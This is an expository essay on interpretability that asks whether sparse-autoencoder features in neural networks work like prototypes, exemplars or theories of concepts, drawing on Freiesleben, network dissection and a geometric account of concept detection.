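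If a feature is a behavioural tendency rather than part of a concept, the choice between prototypes, exemplars and theories may not arise. The strength of the sycophancy feature, for example, might measure how much the model is flattering the user rather than how typical an example of flattery it has recognised. To test this, researchers could have the model read about a courtier who flatters a king and ask it to explain the courtier's motives. If the feature is active and the model's answer depends on it, the feature is more plausibly part of a concept.

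Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, sets two conditions for a part of a network to represent a concept. The part must be active when the concept applies, and removing or changing the part must remove or change the concept's effect on the network's predictions. He argues that single neurons in image classifiers mostly fail to meet these conditions.

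His main example is network dissection, a 2017 method by David Bau and colleagues. People mark where a concept such as an airplane appears in an image, and the researchers compare this region with the one where a unit is most active. The unit's score is the area the two regions share divided by the total area they cover. The best example units scored no more than 0.30, and a score of only 0.04 was enough for Bau and colleagues to count a unit as a concept detector. If each region contains 100 pixels, an overlap of 8 pixels reaches this threshold, since 8/192 is 0.042.

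In one network, up to 37 units counted as airplane units. In later experiments, removing units reduced accuracy on the affected class by about 8% on average and by 50% in an extreme case. Freiesleben takes this as evidence against the idea that single units represent concepts. But if many units together represent airplanes, removing a few may reduce accuracy only slightly. He expects that removing all 37 would also have only a minor effect, but reports no experiment that tested this.

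His two conditions are still a good standard for SAE features and for groups of features. The preeclampsia features in Claude 3.5 Haiku come much closer to meeting these conditions than the airplane units do, since the features were active for a relevant patient and suppressing them changed the diagnostic question the model asked. This doesn't favour one theory of concepts, because a prototype, a set of exemplars or a theory could each be active at the right times and have the right effects.

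Features may not be a network's real units at all. Many directions in activation space represent something recognisable, but a network may also know things that have no direction of their own. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that a system can have knowledge without representing it explicitly. A chess program may move its knights correctly because of the way many of its parts work together, even though no part encodes the rule. Likewise, saying that a model recognises Arabic "with its Arabic feature" leaves open whether it has learned the alphabet or the grammar.

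Features can also have a role that makes sense only inside a computation. A program that repeats a step ten times needs a counter, but the counter doesn't stand for anything in the program's input. If a network has features like this, looking at the texts that activate them may never produce a good label, and it would be a mistake to ask which of those texts is a prototype.

A larger dictionary doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes separately and combines them when needed. Six features describe this well, but an SAE with room for nine might instead learn one for each combination of colour and shape. Williams and colleagues question whether a network has one true decomposition, and argue that different ones can suit different purposes, such as controlling outputs or explaining how a model generalises. If so, a network might seem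 to use prototypes in one useful description and exemplars in another.

### Naming a feature

Suppose a researcher finds a feature with activation strengths of 5 for robins, 4 for sparrows, 1 for bats, 0.5 for penguins and 0 for bricks. The strongest inputs are both birds, so the obvious label is "bird feature". How justified this label is depends on what produces the activations.

If the feature compares inputs with an average bird, the label should describe the centre of the category. The strongest inputs may be caricatures, so the researcher should check that ordinary birds activate the feature more than unusual ones. If the feature adds up resemblances to stored birds, the strongest inputs may come from one crowded part of the category, such as garden birds that are common in the training text. The researcher should sample from every part of the feature's range and may need to use a list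 as the label. If the feature belongs to a theory, the label should depend mainly on what activates it and what it affects, because its strongest inputs may look like those of a feature with a different role.

Freiesleben warns that people tend to find the human concepts they are looking for, and that networks also use patterns that people don't. For instance, a certain texture can reliably indicate a sweater, although people hardly rely on it. Researchers could easily label a feature for that texture "sweater". The label would fit the feature's behavior on ordinary photographs, but not on a drawing of a sweater or on a cushion made of the same wool.

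### Setting a threshold

To use the feature as a detector, the researcher has to choose an activation threshold. No threshold separates the birds from everything else. A threshold of 2 misses the penguin, while a threshold of 0 catches both the penguin and the bat.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, explain precisely when such a separation is possible. They define a concept as a set of data points and compare it with the set of inputs that activate an SAE feature above zero. Learning a concept means that the two sets match. The weakest kind of match is detection, where the feature is active for practically every member of the concept but may also be active for non-members. Separation also requires the feature to be inactive for every non-member in the data. Approximation measures how well the sets match across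 the whole activation space, including regions that contain no data.

The bird feature detects birds but does not separate them from bats. Zhang and colleagues prove that a single feature in a standard ReLU SAE can separate a concept only if a flat boundary divides all its members from everything else. Several features can do better if all of them have to be active at once. Even then, they cannot separate the concept if a non-member lies between members, for example if a bat's vector is halfway between a robin's and a penguin's.

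This definition makes many questions about features measurable, but by itself it doesn't represent typicality. A robin with an activation of 5 and a penguin with an activation of 0.5 both belong to the feature's set, and the set doesn't record that the robin is the better example. A series of sets could restore the grades, with one for inputs above 0, another for inputs above 1, and so on. The definition can also miss differences that matter in explanations. If the animals with hearts are exactly the animals with kidneys, then *animal with a heart* and *animal with kidneys* are the same set, though they play different roles in a theory of the body.

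The three theories imply different ways to improve the detector. On a prototype account, the researcher should estimate where membership begins, as in Hampton's threshold model, and perhaps add a second prototype for birds like penguins. On an exemplar account, the researcher would do better to compare each input with known birds and known bats, and to collect more examples where the detector makes mistakes. On a theory account, no fixed threshold will work, because even a weak activation can be decisive when other features explain why it is weak.

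The choice has more serious consequences for a feature that detects unsafe code. A threshold based on textbook examples could miss an unusual vulnerability, just as the bird detector missed the penguin. Lowering the threshold would catch more of these vulnerabilities but also cause more false alarms.

### Predicting the response to an unusual case

Suppose now that the model reads about an invented bird, the morrel, which lives on a remote island, is active at night and cannot fly. The three theories make different predictions about the bird feature:

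- **Prototype theory:** The response depends on how far the morrel is from the average bird. Any other bird at the same distance should produce about the same response, provided that the feature gives equal weight to the ways in which they differ.
- **Exemplar theory:** The response depends on which birds the network learned about. If it had read much more about kiwis, which are also flightless and active at night, the response to the morrel should be stronger, even if the average bird had hardly changed.
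- **Theory-theory:** The response depends on the explanation. It should be stronger if the text explains that the morrel's ancestors lost the ability to fly because the island had no predators, and weaker if it reveals that the morrel is a machine built to look like a bird.

Users can also use these predictions to anticipate mistakes. A prototype-like feature should be least reliable on inputs far from the average, and an exemplar-like feature should be least reliable on inputs with few similar training examples. A feature that reflects causal knowledge should handle both kinds of input better, but it may fail when the causal explanation is false or missing.

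A feature that reflects only association can also fail when people act on it. Freiesleben cites a case in which buying a bird could make someone eligible for a loan. Even if people with more pets are more likely to repay their loans, getting another pet does not make anyone more creditworthy. The association may predict repayment well until applicants learn about it and start buying birds to qualify.
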